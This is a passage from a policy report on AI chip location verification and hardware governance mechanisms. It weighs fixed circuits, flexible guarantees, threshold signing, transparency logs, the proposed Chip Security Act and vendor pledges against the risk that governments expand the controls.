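Inspections help because the reply proves only that something near the landmark holds the chip's key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract that key. A smuggler could then leave the key on a small computer in Johor and run the chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

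### A circuit that can give only one answer

Engineers could make this check hard for a government to expand by giving the chip's part of it to a circuit that can only sign a random number. Nobody could reprogram that circuit to report what the chip is computing or to shut the chip down. The vendor would have to make new chips to add either function, and chips already in use would stay as they were. Transformer reported that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

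The circuit doesn't restrict all four kinds of expansion equally, though.

| Expansion of | Does the fixed circuit prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Content | Yes for the circuit itself, but other software on the server can still report more |
| People | No, because a government can make more owners connect their chips to a landmark |
| Places | No, because a second government can set up landmarks of its own |
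| Actions | The circuit can't stop the chip, but the vendor can punish an owner whose chip fails |

The versions closest to being used aren't fixed in this way. IAPS concluded that a pure-software version was feasible, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses one that would need only a firmware update. According to one IAPS estimate in Transformer, chipmakers could deploy such a system in as little as six months. That speed appeals to officials who want to stop smuggling now, but the vendor could use the same update mechanism to add functions later.

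The chips also hold more information than a location check needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has built-in counters for its calculations, memory accesses, power use and data traffic. Firmware can read these counters, so an update could attach their values to every location reply. Whoever runs the landmark could then see how hard the chip was working as well as roughly where it was.

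Some supporters of location checks already propose further uses for them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable checks could spare third countries from stricter export controls. In the same sentence, they suggest deactivating chips that turn up in countries under those controls. The proposal is open and a reasonable way to enforce the law. But it would turn a reporting function into a kill switch, and a buyer who had agreed only to the reporting would have good reason to prefer the fixed circuit.

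### What fixing a function costs

The main drawback of a fixed function is that nobody can repair it. In September 2019 a security researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the first code an iPhone runs at startup. Apple had put that code in read-only memory to keep attackers from altering it, so Apple couldn't correct it either. Every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X had the flaw, and the phones already sold will always have it. A similar mistake in a location circuit might let smugglers copy the keys of a whole generation of chips.

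Export rules also change faster than chips do. In January 2025 the US government published a framework that sorted countries into tiers with different limits on AI chips. In May it announced that it would rescind the framework. A chip with those tiers built into its silicon would have kept enforcing them for the rest of its working life. A vendor can avoid this by keeping the list of permitted countries on the landmark server, but then whoever runs the server can forbid more countries without changing the chip.

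Even a simple circuit can be used for broad control. One design that Ansari reviews, by the compute security specialist James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block permits a certain amount of computation, then prevents any more until it gets a newly signed licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The circuit does only one job, and the keys it uses to check licences are in read-only memory. But unlike a circuit that can only report a location, it lets whoever signs the licences refuse to renew one until the owner submits to an audit, pays a fee or hands over a list of customers.

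### Flexible guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose flexHEG, a control whose rules can change, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They wrote about flexHEG in three parts for the British research agency ARIA.

In their design, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a secure enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detector erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The detector works separately from everything else so that nobody can set it off remotely.

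The enclosure also contains a *guarantee processor*, a second computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, encrypt them and sign statements about them. It could prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. If three devices had contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, their processors could combine their signed records into one statement that the total was below 10. An inspector would learn nothing else about the model.

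Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove such claims. Alternatively, the processor could enforce a *ruleset* and block a training run that exceeded a limit. The design does not specify who may change the ruleset. It could be the owner alone or a group of states acting together.

Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be changeable because they are preparing for dangers that nobody can yet describe precisely. They assume that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, but acknowledge that the specific risks they discuss are speculative to varying degrees. If states built today's best guess into the hardware permanently, the limits would become outdated. With flexHEG, states could agree on a new limit and send it to every chip without negotiating a new treaty for each problem. Updates could also correct mistakes, which the first versions would probably contain.

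They also propose several safeguards against abuse. The design would be open to inspection, and several major states would have to approve each rule. For location checks, chips could contact the landmarks anonymously and accept landmarks run by different states, so no single government could disable a chip by refusing to answer it.

### The update path

David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG included a stronger safeguard, a ruleset that would have restricted all future rulesets so that no update could make the chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language. They would then have to write a permanent layer of firmware to check every update against those definitions, and get it right the first time. Even then, the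 people in charge of the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

Without that safeguard, updates are the easiest way to expand the controls. Whoever can repair the guarantee processor can also give it a new rule or change who must approve the next update. The processor already has access to the chip's data and can stop the chip, so the cost of building (B) would be low for almost any demand that software can define. The change could also spread quickly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install new firmware every three months or else block the chip. That would keep security fixes up to date, but an owner who rejected a new rule would lose the use of the hardware.

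Expiring licences can also work as a kill switch, because the authority can stop a chip by withholding its next licence. The chip's owner could intercept a signal ordering it to stop, but can't produce a signed renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe expiring licences as the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely.

The flexHEG proposal would limit that power with a *baseline ruleset*, which it compares to a bill of rights. Under these rules, a chip whose licence had expired could still do work that is known to be safe, or work in a cluster too small to be dangerous. But owners can rely on the baseline only if nobody can force changes to it, and in that case nobody can reliably fix its loopholes, which is also the drawback of a fixed circuit.

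Petrie and colleagues think the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the chips only for verification, with no forced updates. This is their most convincing answer to the objection, because neither the vendor nor a foreign state could then stop a chip. Owners would still have little protection from their own government, which could pass a law requiring them to supply the chips' proofs. Petrie and colleagues reply that verification gives states no coercive power they did not already have. That may be true, but a government could use the same legal power to get more information if chips could prove detailed claims about their work.

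A chipmaker can't use flexHEG to support a pledge yet. Ansari reports that nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of on-chip measurement. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and enough chips would have it four years after that. All of a chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, which would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. Ansari recommends hardware that reliably shows tampering over hardware that tries to make tampering impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on evidence of interference.

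### Splitting the power to sign

Today a chipmaker can usually sign new firmware by itself, so a government has to pressure only one company. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires a processor that accepts updates only if the necessary parties have authorised them. One way to do this is *threshold signing*, in which an update is valid only if a set number of separate key holders approve it.

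Suppose seven organisations each hold a key and five must sign any update. A state that controls three of them can't force an expansion alone, because it needs two more signatures. But it can block every update, including a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, because the other four organisations can provide only four signatures.

| Signatures required out of 7 | Holders needed to push an expansion | Holders needed to block all updates |
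|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to eight, so any change that makes expansion harder makes blocking easier. If firmware also expires every three months, three holders could disable every chip within that time by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the series, considers extending the life of existing updates when the approvers disagree. The chips would then keep running, but any known flaws would remain.

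Engineers could try to solve this by requiring fewer key holders to approve security fixes than new rules. But a single update can contain both, so someone has to decide which threshold applies. The key holders would need to read the code themselves or trust someone who had.

The protection also depends on whether the holders are independent of one another. Suppose each of the seven has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to a particular demand. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five give in is about 3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a vendor that signs alone. Now suppose four of them are in one country and always make the same choice. The demand then succeeds if those four and at least one of the other three give in. The chance of that is about 20 per cent, so most of the protection is lost even though there are still seven keys.

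People in different countries already share responsibility for a key that helps secure the internet. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, oversees the top-level key in the system that proves address records are genuine. Seven volunteers from around the world hold cards for recovering the key's backup, and any recovery requires five of them. This shows that the logistics of sharing a key across countries are manageable. It is weaker evidence of how holders would behave under pressure, because recovering a lost key harms nobody's interests, while a rule about AI chips could cost a country billions of dollars.

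Key holders in rival countries would be the hardest to recruit for a secret expansion. If Washington asked for a new reporting function, a Chinese key holder would refuse and probably publish the request. But the Chinese holder might also refuse a security fix until Washington relaxed an export rule. For the same reason, the US government would be unlikely to accept Chinese key holders for a control meant to keep chips out of China. Rival holders make more sense under a treaty that both governments want. For an American export rule, companies and institutes in Japan, the Netherlands or Singapore might be more realistic holders. They have some independence from Washington, though their governments have their own interests and Washington can pressure them too.

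### Making changes visible

With split keys alone, customers can't see what the holders have signed. A *transparency log* is a public record that people can add to but not delete from. If a vendor has to enter each firmware version in the log, it can't give one customer a special version without leaving a trace.

The log's operator computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every entry, then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one value remains. Altering an old entry would change that final value. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final values they receive.

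Public logs have already exposed unauthorised activity on the web. Browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, and the companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never asked for. A Symantec subsidiary had issued it during testing, and Symantec dismissed the employees responsible.

On a chip, a log restrains the vendor only if the chip can't run firmware that isn't in the log. If the vendor expanded the controls, the log would then contain the new firmware's fingerprint, but customers couldn't tell from the fingerprint what had changed. To find out, they would need the source code and a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling the code that gives everyone exactly the same file. Anyone could then compile the published code and check that the result matches the logged fingerprint. Petrie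 and colleagues recommend that chip companies open up their existing components, such as the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs.

Some of the necessary parts already have published designs. One is Caliptra, a security component whose developers include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It checks a chip's firmware at startup and records the firmware's fingerprint for attestation. Caliptra can also require the owner's signature on its own firmware as well as the vendor's, so an owner could reject an update. But customers can't see whether the factory built the circuit as published. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking sample components apart to compare them with the design, but this destroys the samples and can't establish for certain that the other components match.

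| Measure | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | This version is in the public record | The version is harmless |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the published code | The code has no hidden flaw or unwelcome rule |
| Open hardware design | The published design does what reviewers found | The factory built that design |
| Attestation | A genuine chip reports running this firmware | The firmware is narrow in purpose |

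Even all four measures together wouldn't prevent an expansion. If a law ordered Nvidia to add a shutdown command, the company could write the code, publish it, log it and install it. Customers would know, and could complain, sue or plan to buy elsewhere. Visibility therefore works best against secret orders and against vendors with a lot of trust to lose.

### A working case at Apple

Apple has used several of these measures since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a transparency log. Before an iPhone sends a request, the servers must attest to the software they are running. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the user's internet address, which makes it harder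 for Apple to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

Apple also publishes the server software, some of its source code, and tools that let researchers run it on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. Outsiders can check many of Apple's claims without its permission, which is a much stronger basis for trust than a promise. Apple has also shown that a large company can run such a system for ordinary customers.

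Apple could still expand what the servers do without anyone else's signature. If a government ordered it to keep copies of certain requests, Apple could write a new version of the software, log it and start using it. The new entry would appear in the log at once, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind it, so researchers might not find the change until then. An expansion that lasted a month could be over before anyone outside Apple had examined it.

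The phone's part of the check is another weakness, because Apple can update the operating system that decides which log to trust and whether to refuse an unlisted server. An order to weaken that part would bypass all the safeguards on the server. Researchers might notice, since many people study new versions of the iPhone's software, but they wouldn't have a public record like the one for the servers.

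### Proving who approved a secret list

Logs and published code are less useful when the rules must stay secret. For example, nobody can publish a list of abuse images for inspection. A government might also want to keep secret which customers or patterns of use would trigger a chip's alarm.

Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer addressed this problem for photo matching in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They designed cryptographic proofs for three claims:

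- **Approval.** Named outside groups have approved the list that the service uses. Users can check this without seeing the list.
- **Absence.** A particular lawful image is not on the list. A protest movement could ask for this proof about a well-known photograph of its march.
- **Notice.** If the system wrongly flags a user's content, the user will eventually learn about it.

The first proof would have improved on Apple's two-jurisdiction rule of 2021, which Apple would have applied itself. With Scheffler and colleagues' method, anyone could have checked that the groups had approved the list, and Apple couldn't have quietly dropped a group.

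The proof of approval doesn't show that the groups are independent or that they looked at the images carefully. The second proof would reveal a banned leaflet that two governments had pressed their groups to approve, but only if someone asked about it and the service agreed to answer, and nobody can ask about every lawful picture. With the third, users find out only after the system has exposed their content. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't determine whether a list or the system that uses it deserves trust.

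A chipmaker could adapt these methods to a secret ruleset. It could prove that five named organisations had approved the rules, or that the rules didn't cover a certain type of scientific simulation. It could also guarantee that owners would eventually learn if their chips had raised an alarm. It would be harder to prove that something is absent from a ruleset than from a list, because a general rule can cover cases it doesn't mention.

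### New chips, contracts and drivers

Each of these safeguards protects only the chip it is built into, and the vendor can leave it out of the next one. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. A customer who bought chips with a fixed location circuit would keep that protection for as long as the chips were worth running, but would eventually have to replace them with whatever Nvidia was selling by then. The change would at least be slow, and a careful customer could spot it by comparing the designs before ordering.

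States could abandon a shared system in the same way. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make chips could gradually leave a flexHEG agreement by making chips without the enclosure. In their simple model of when states would prefer to stay, the agreement can hold if other members detect a defection early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less. Members must also believe that catastrophe is at least 10 per cent likely without coordination, and must not value victory much more than the existing balance of power. These are assumptions about how governments think, and that thinking could change with the next election or crisis.

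A vendor can change a chip's controls without making new silicon, because it also supplies the driver, the software through which a computer uses the chip. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. The limit relied partly on the driver, and in March Nvidia accidentally removed it by releasing the wrong test version of that software. In May Nvidia announced the same limit for newly made versions of three other cards. No government was involved, and most gamers probably approved.

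Vendors can also use contracts, without any code, to restrict how their chips are used. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card drivers to prohibit most uses in data centres, where it preferred to sell more expensive chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have still linked large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, and they suggest that chip companies could gain from monitoring that keeps each product in its intended market. A vendor may therefore have its own reasons to expand a control before a government asks.

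Nvidia didn't have to change its chips to require cloud operators outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). A location circuit that could give only one answer would not have prevented this, because the extra reports come from a program on the server and the operators need Nvidia's next shipment.

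## Laws, contracts and audits that hold a pledge in place

A law or a contract might stop a vendor from adding a program to the server or a condition to the next sale, which a fixed circuit can't do. But the law can also work against customers, because a vendor can't credibly promise to disobey a valid law at home, where prosecutors can charge its managers. Customers should therefore find out what the home government may lawfully order before they rely on a pledge. For American chipmakers, much will depend on the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them to China or another barred country.

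### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

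On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to put the Act in the final package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the Act had undergone "minimal changes" and that the text could come out within days. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

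Until the bill's final text is out, the best guide to its wording is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which its Republican sponsor offered on 28 June. Under that version, the Commerce Department would report within 210 days on which mechanisms it planned to require. Within a year of enactment, it would have to require every covered AI chip sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted it.

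The mechanism can be outside the chip. The department could accept periodic inspections, or statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. It could also require timed message exchanges with a landmark server, or anything else that gives it enough confidence. The rules could differ by region and company. A vendor that switched off its location function could therefore keep exporting if the department accepted inspections instead. That may be hard to arrange. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners can move incriminating hardware before a periodic inspection, and officials who agree will prefer the message exchanges.

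The amendment also allows the department to do more than check a chip's location. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end-user, and could require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chip to supply this information.

The department could later require further mechanisms. It would have to assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and again in each of the next three years, and it could impose any it judged appropriate within two years of each assessment. If the Act takes effect in December 2026, the last assessment is due by December 2031, and the department could impose requirements based on it until the end of 2033. A chipmaker that publishes a pledge in 2027 can't know what the government will require it to build by then.

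### The clause about kill switches

The Act's supporters often answer fears of expansion by citing a limiting clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wrote that an earlier version of the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware (*The Chip Security Act*). FDD Action (2026), which also lobbied for the bill, wrote that the clause ensures that the mechanisms do not affect how chips work.

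The June wording gives less protection. It begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to", and the first item listed is to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means making a chip work only inside a permitted area.) The clause prevents anyone from arguing that the Act obliges the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary from choosing to require one.

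Two other provisions make that choice easier. The assessments of future mechanisms must cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of a chip, and preventing the chip from running for an unauthorised user would fit that description. The limiting clause also preserves all the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences, so it could try to make a shutdown function one of them without relying on the Act.

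A chipmaker could reasonably reply that Congress mentioned kill switches by name in order to disclaim them, so a court might conclude that Congress didn't expect the department to impose them under a general power. The bill's history helps this argument. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a non-profit group that opposed the bill, quoted an instruction in the original Senate version for officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Huizenga's text contains no such instruction.

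But the chipmaker might struggle to get a court hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from the usual procedure for judicial review, and Huizenga's amendment extends that exemption to the Chip Security Act. The company could still claim that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Disobeying while it waited for a ruling would be dangerous, because the amendment treats any violation as a violation of the 2018 law, under which a wilful offender can face up to 20 years in prison.

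The sponsors softened the bill considerably between its introduction and June 2026. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, noticed most of these changes in the March version.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| First assessment of improvements | Within one year | Within two years |
| Improvements found appropriate | The Secretary *shall* require them | The Secretary *may* require them |
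| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | In the Senate bill | Replaced by a general power to study other methods |

The June text also lets the department choose whether to impose a duty to report failed checks, which the March version had required it to do. These changes give industry more time and officials more discretion. A cautious Secretary could keep the Act to a narrow location check, but a later one could greatly expand the controls without returning to Congress.

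The clause would protect customers much better if it said, "The Secretary may not require, under this or any other law, a mechanism that can slow or disable a chip." An official who wanted a kill switch would first have to get Congress to repeal the clause.

### What a later Congress can do

Congress could change even a flat ban, and it could do so through the defence bill it passes every year. The December 2026 defence bill carries the Act, and the next one will follow in December 2027. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a different leadership will write the next bill. That leadership may not want weaker controls, since both parties back the current bill.

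Repealing the ban would at least be visible. Legislators would have to publish the text and vote on it, and chipmakers could lobby against it. Like a transparency log for firmware, the ban prevents the government from expanding the control in secret, at least under that law.

It is uncertain how much the lobbying would achieve. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package, Eastland reported. A year later it could no longer do this, because its board was investigating its chief executive over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and lawmakers were competing to look tough on the company. North and Weingast thought that Parliament's restraint after 1688 rested partly on the many interests that would oppose a new royal bureaucracy. The interests that would defend a limit on chip controls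 are much narrower, and they lost much of their influence within a year.

### Foster's account and his next bill

Supporters say that software could locate a chip to within about 50 miles without changing its hardware or seeing what it computes. They also argue, reasonably, that countries that can prove where their chips are could be allowed to buy more of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy answered that attackers could exploit the mechanism to find or disable chips in sensitive systems, and that knowing a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether it serves a reputable cloud company or a Chinese front.

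The industry also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

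Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account deserves some caution because he is campaigning for the bill. But by the end of November Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to use software that reports location, which makes his story easier to believe. The two positions may not conflict, because a well-resourced company can find a task easy even if its trade association considers it unproven across the industry.

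The episode gives customers reason to be wary of what vendors say about B, the cost of building what a government demands. A vendor that opposes a mandate has an incentive to make B sound large. Its customers may be reassured by the claim that an expansion is impractical, then learn that the company's engineers never thought so.

Foster's plans also show how soon expansion can begin. Foster co-sponsored the location check and was already planning a further control on the chips before Congress had passed the first. The Act would let officials find out where a chip is but not turn it off. According to Infobae, which relayed the same interview, Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to *operate* an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The issuer could then disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence,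 as with the expiring licences in the flexHEG proposal. Foster has announced this plan openly, and nobody knows how much support it will get.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 limits what the government may order technology companies to do. Police and intelligence agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, issue a notice compelling it to use an ability it already has, or obtain a technical capability notice compelling it to build a new one. None of these may have the effect of making a company build a *systemic weakness* into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or of preventing it from repairing one.

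The ban on blocking repairs might help a company that wanted to remove its own access to customers' data, as Apple has done, if a court accepted that this access was a weakness and not just a product feature.

The definition of "systemic" narrows the protection. It covers a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but not one that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The law tries to prevent abuse of this exception by also barring anything likely to endanger other people's secure information. Companies and cryptographers objected from the start that the boundary was unclear, since a tool built for one phone may work on all of them. Apple had made the same argument about the San Bernardino phone.

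The ban also covers only one kind of harm. Suppose a chip already reported which country it was in, and Australia wanted it to do more. The table shows how the law would apply on a plain reading, which no court has confirmed.

| Order | Would the ban stop it? |
|---|---|
| Break the encryption that protects every chip's reports | Yes |
| Pass on the reports of one suspect company | Probably not, because the target is a particular person or firm |
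| Report how busy every chip is | Perhaps not, if outsiders can't get at the data |
| Let the police shut down any chip | Unclear, and it would depend on whether the command exposed chips to hackers |

The Act's ban on weaknesses covers security but not scope, so a control can comply with it and still do far more than its buyers agreed to. Other parts of the Act require orders to be reasonable and proportionate, which may stop some demands to expand controls.

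In Australia, a company that receives a proposed capability notice can also ask a technical expert and a retired judge to assess it before the company has to build anything. The attorney-general must consider their report but doesn't have to follow it. In 2020 James Renwick, then the official reviewer of Australia's security laws, recommended moving the power to approve compulsory notices to an independent tribunal.

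Customers would hear little about this, because disclosing a notice without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison. The Act also protects complying companies from civil lawsuits, so a customer whose contract forbids expanding the controls might be unable to enforce it.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Even if no vendor can promise to break the law, it can promise to use every lawful means of resistance. Microsoft made such a promise in April 2025, when many European governments feared that Washington might cut off their access to American cloud services. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that if any government ordered the company to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, including in court. Microsoft said it would put this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission,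 and that the commitment would bind both the parent company and its subsidiaries.

Microsoft's promise is narrower than Apple's 2021 pledge, because Microsoft did not say that it would win in court or that it would disobey if it lost. It is also easier to believe, because a vendor can keep it without breaking the law, and a government customer can sue if the company complies without contesting the demand. Litigation also gives customers time to move their data.

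In case it lost in court, Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them. A chipmaker could do something similar with its drivers and firmware, so that customers could maintain their chips if the company had to cut them off. The copies would help only customers with enough engineers to use them, and security fixes for a complex chip would be hard to write without the people who designed it.

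The commitment did not cover smaller suspensions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, because disconnecting one official is different from suspending an institution. But a government that can get individuals disconnected may have little need for the larger order that Microsoft promised to fight.

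The promise also did not rule out the disclosure of data. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. Asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never hand French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent, he said he could not, and added that it had never happened. He explained that the company contests requests it considers unfounded but must comply with valid ones.

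Carniaux's answer was more useful to a customer than most of the company's published assurances because he could have faced prosecution for lying and the senators had asked about the hard case, a valid order. Buyers who can't summon executives can take a similar approach by asking a vendor to state in a signed contract what it would do if it lost in court.

In November 2020, Microsoft promised its business and public-sector customers that it would compensate their users if it disclosed the users' data to a government in violation of European privacy law and the disclosure harmed them. A vendor with such a clause risks money as well as its reputation. But the clause covers only unlawful disclosure, and the expansions that customers fear most may be lawful.

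### Outside assessments

A contract is little use to customers who never find out the vendor has broken it. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) tries to provide some assurance about events that companies can't discuss in public. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies commit to principles on free expression and privacy, such as interpreting government demands narrowly and challenging those that appear unlawful.

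An outside assessor periodically examines each company's procedures and a selection of real cases. GNI's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles. The assessor can see internal records that journalists couldn't get, and a company that expects questions about a case has a reason to handle it properly. GNI is therefore good at finding out whether a company has a working process for refusing demands.

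A Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment is much less able to detect a secret concession. Companies help choose the cases that assessors review, and can withhold information that the law forbids them to share or that their lawyers consider privileged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI in October 2013 because it no longer believed that member companies could speak freely about American surveillance, even inside the organisation.

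In July 2016 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced that its board had found Yahoo and four other companies compliant with its principles. Three months later Reuters revealed Yahoo's secret email scanning. GNI might have judged the scanning compatible with its principles if Yahoo was obeying a valid order, but it could hardly assess an order that Yahoo was not allowed to mention.

Someone auditing a chip would be in a better position, because they can examine a physical object. A secret court order can silence a company's lawyers, but an auditor can still buy a chip from a shop in Frankfurt and check whether its firmware matches the published version. A pledge should therefore require the auditor to test chips, with interviews of managers as a supplement.

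### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to reveal secret orders with a *warrant canary*, a regular statement that the company has not received a certain kind of order. If such an order arrives, the company leaves the statement out so that readers can infer it received one. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

Apple wrote in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law that allowed secret demands for business records. Its next reports omitted the statement. Journalists noticed in September 2014, but they couldn't tell whether Apple had received an order. The Justice Department had changed its rules on how companies could count national security orders, and Apple might have rewritten the report for that reason. When Reddit, the discussion site, dropped a similar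 statement in 2016, its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment.

A canary can also give only one signal. Once a company has removed it, customers won't learn of any later orders, and they can't tell whether the first order concerned one customer or demanded a redesign of the product. American courts haven't settled whether the government can make a company keep publishing a false statement. In 2015 Australia made it an offence to reveal whether certain warrants for journalists' communications data exist or do not exist, which rules out a canary about them.

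A chip vendor could make the signal more precise by stating with each firmware release that no government had asked for any function in that version. If version 14 comes with this statement and version 15 doesn't, researchers know which code to compare.

### A sample pledge

A vendor can combine these instruments in a pledge for a chip that reports only the country it is in. The wording below is for a US-based vendor, and the numbers are illustrative.

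1. The location function tells the chip's owner, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which country the chip is in. It reports nothing else and can't slow, restrict or stop the chip. We will not expand it through the chip, its drivers, our servers or our terms of sale.
2. The function covers only data-centre chips that we export. We will not extend it to other products or send its reports to another government.
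3. Chips will accept new firmware for this function only with the approval of five of seven named organisations. No more than two of them may be under the jurisdiction of any one government.
4. We will publish the source code of every version, and the names of the organisations that approved it, at least 30 days before any chip runs it. We may release an urgent security fix sooner, but we will publish it on the same day.
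5. An auditor chosen by our customers will test chips bought on the open market at least once a year. The auditor will publish the results and state whether anyone restricted the audit.
6. If a government orders us to expand the function, we will contest the order in court and tell our customers as soon as the law allows. If we lose, we will withdraw the function wherever the law permits, and offer inspections in its place.
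7. If the function expands for any reason, including a government order, we will pay each owner $5,000 for every affected chip, whenever the expansion comes to light.

The first clause covers drivers, servers and terms of sale because Nvidia expanded its requirements for cloud companies without changing a chip. Vendors should not shorten the clause to "no kill switches", because that would leave out everything else a customer might object to.

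The third clause uses threshold signing: five of seven organisations must sign any change, and no government may control the keys of more than two. Two governments acting together would therefore be one signature short of forcing an expansion. A single government couldn't block a repair, because that takes three refusals. An American administration might well reject this arrangement for an American export rule. A vendor that couldn't get it approved would have to say so, and its pledge would be weaker.

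A vendor could exploit the fourth clause by describing an expansion as an urgent fix. Publishing the code the same day would limit the damage to what the new version could do before anyone read it.

The sixth clause follows Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection in Britain, though the vendor would remove the control itself, and owners would lose nothing. The clause could work under Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, which lets the department accept inspections. But if the department insisted on location messages or the expanded function, the vendor could withdraw only by giving up exports to the places concerned. Few chipmakers would do that, and the clause allows for this with the words "wherever the law permits".

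### How large the payment has to be

The payment adds a term, P, to the inequality from the start of this report. A vendor now refuses if

R < d × (T + P) + B.

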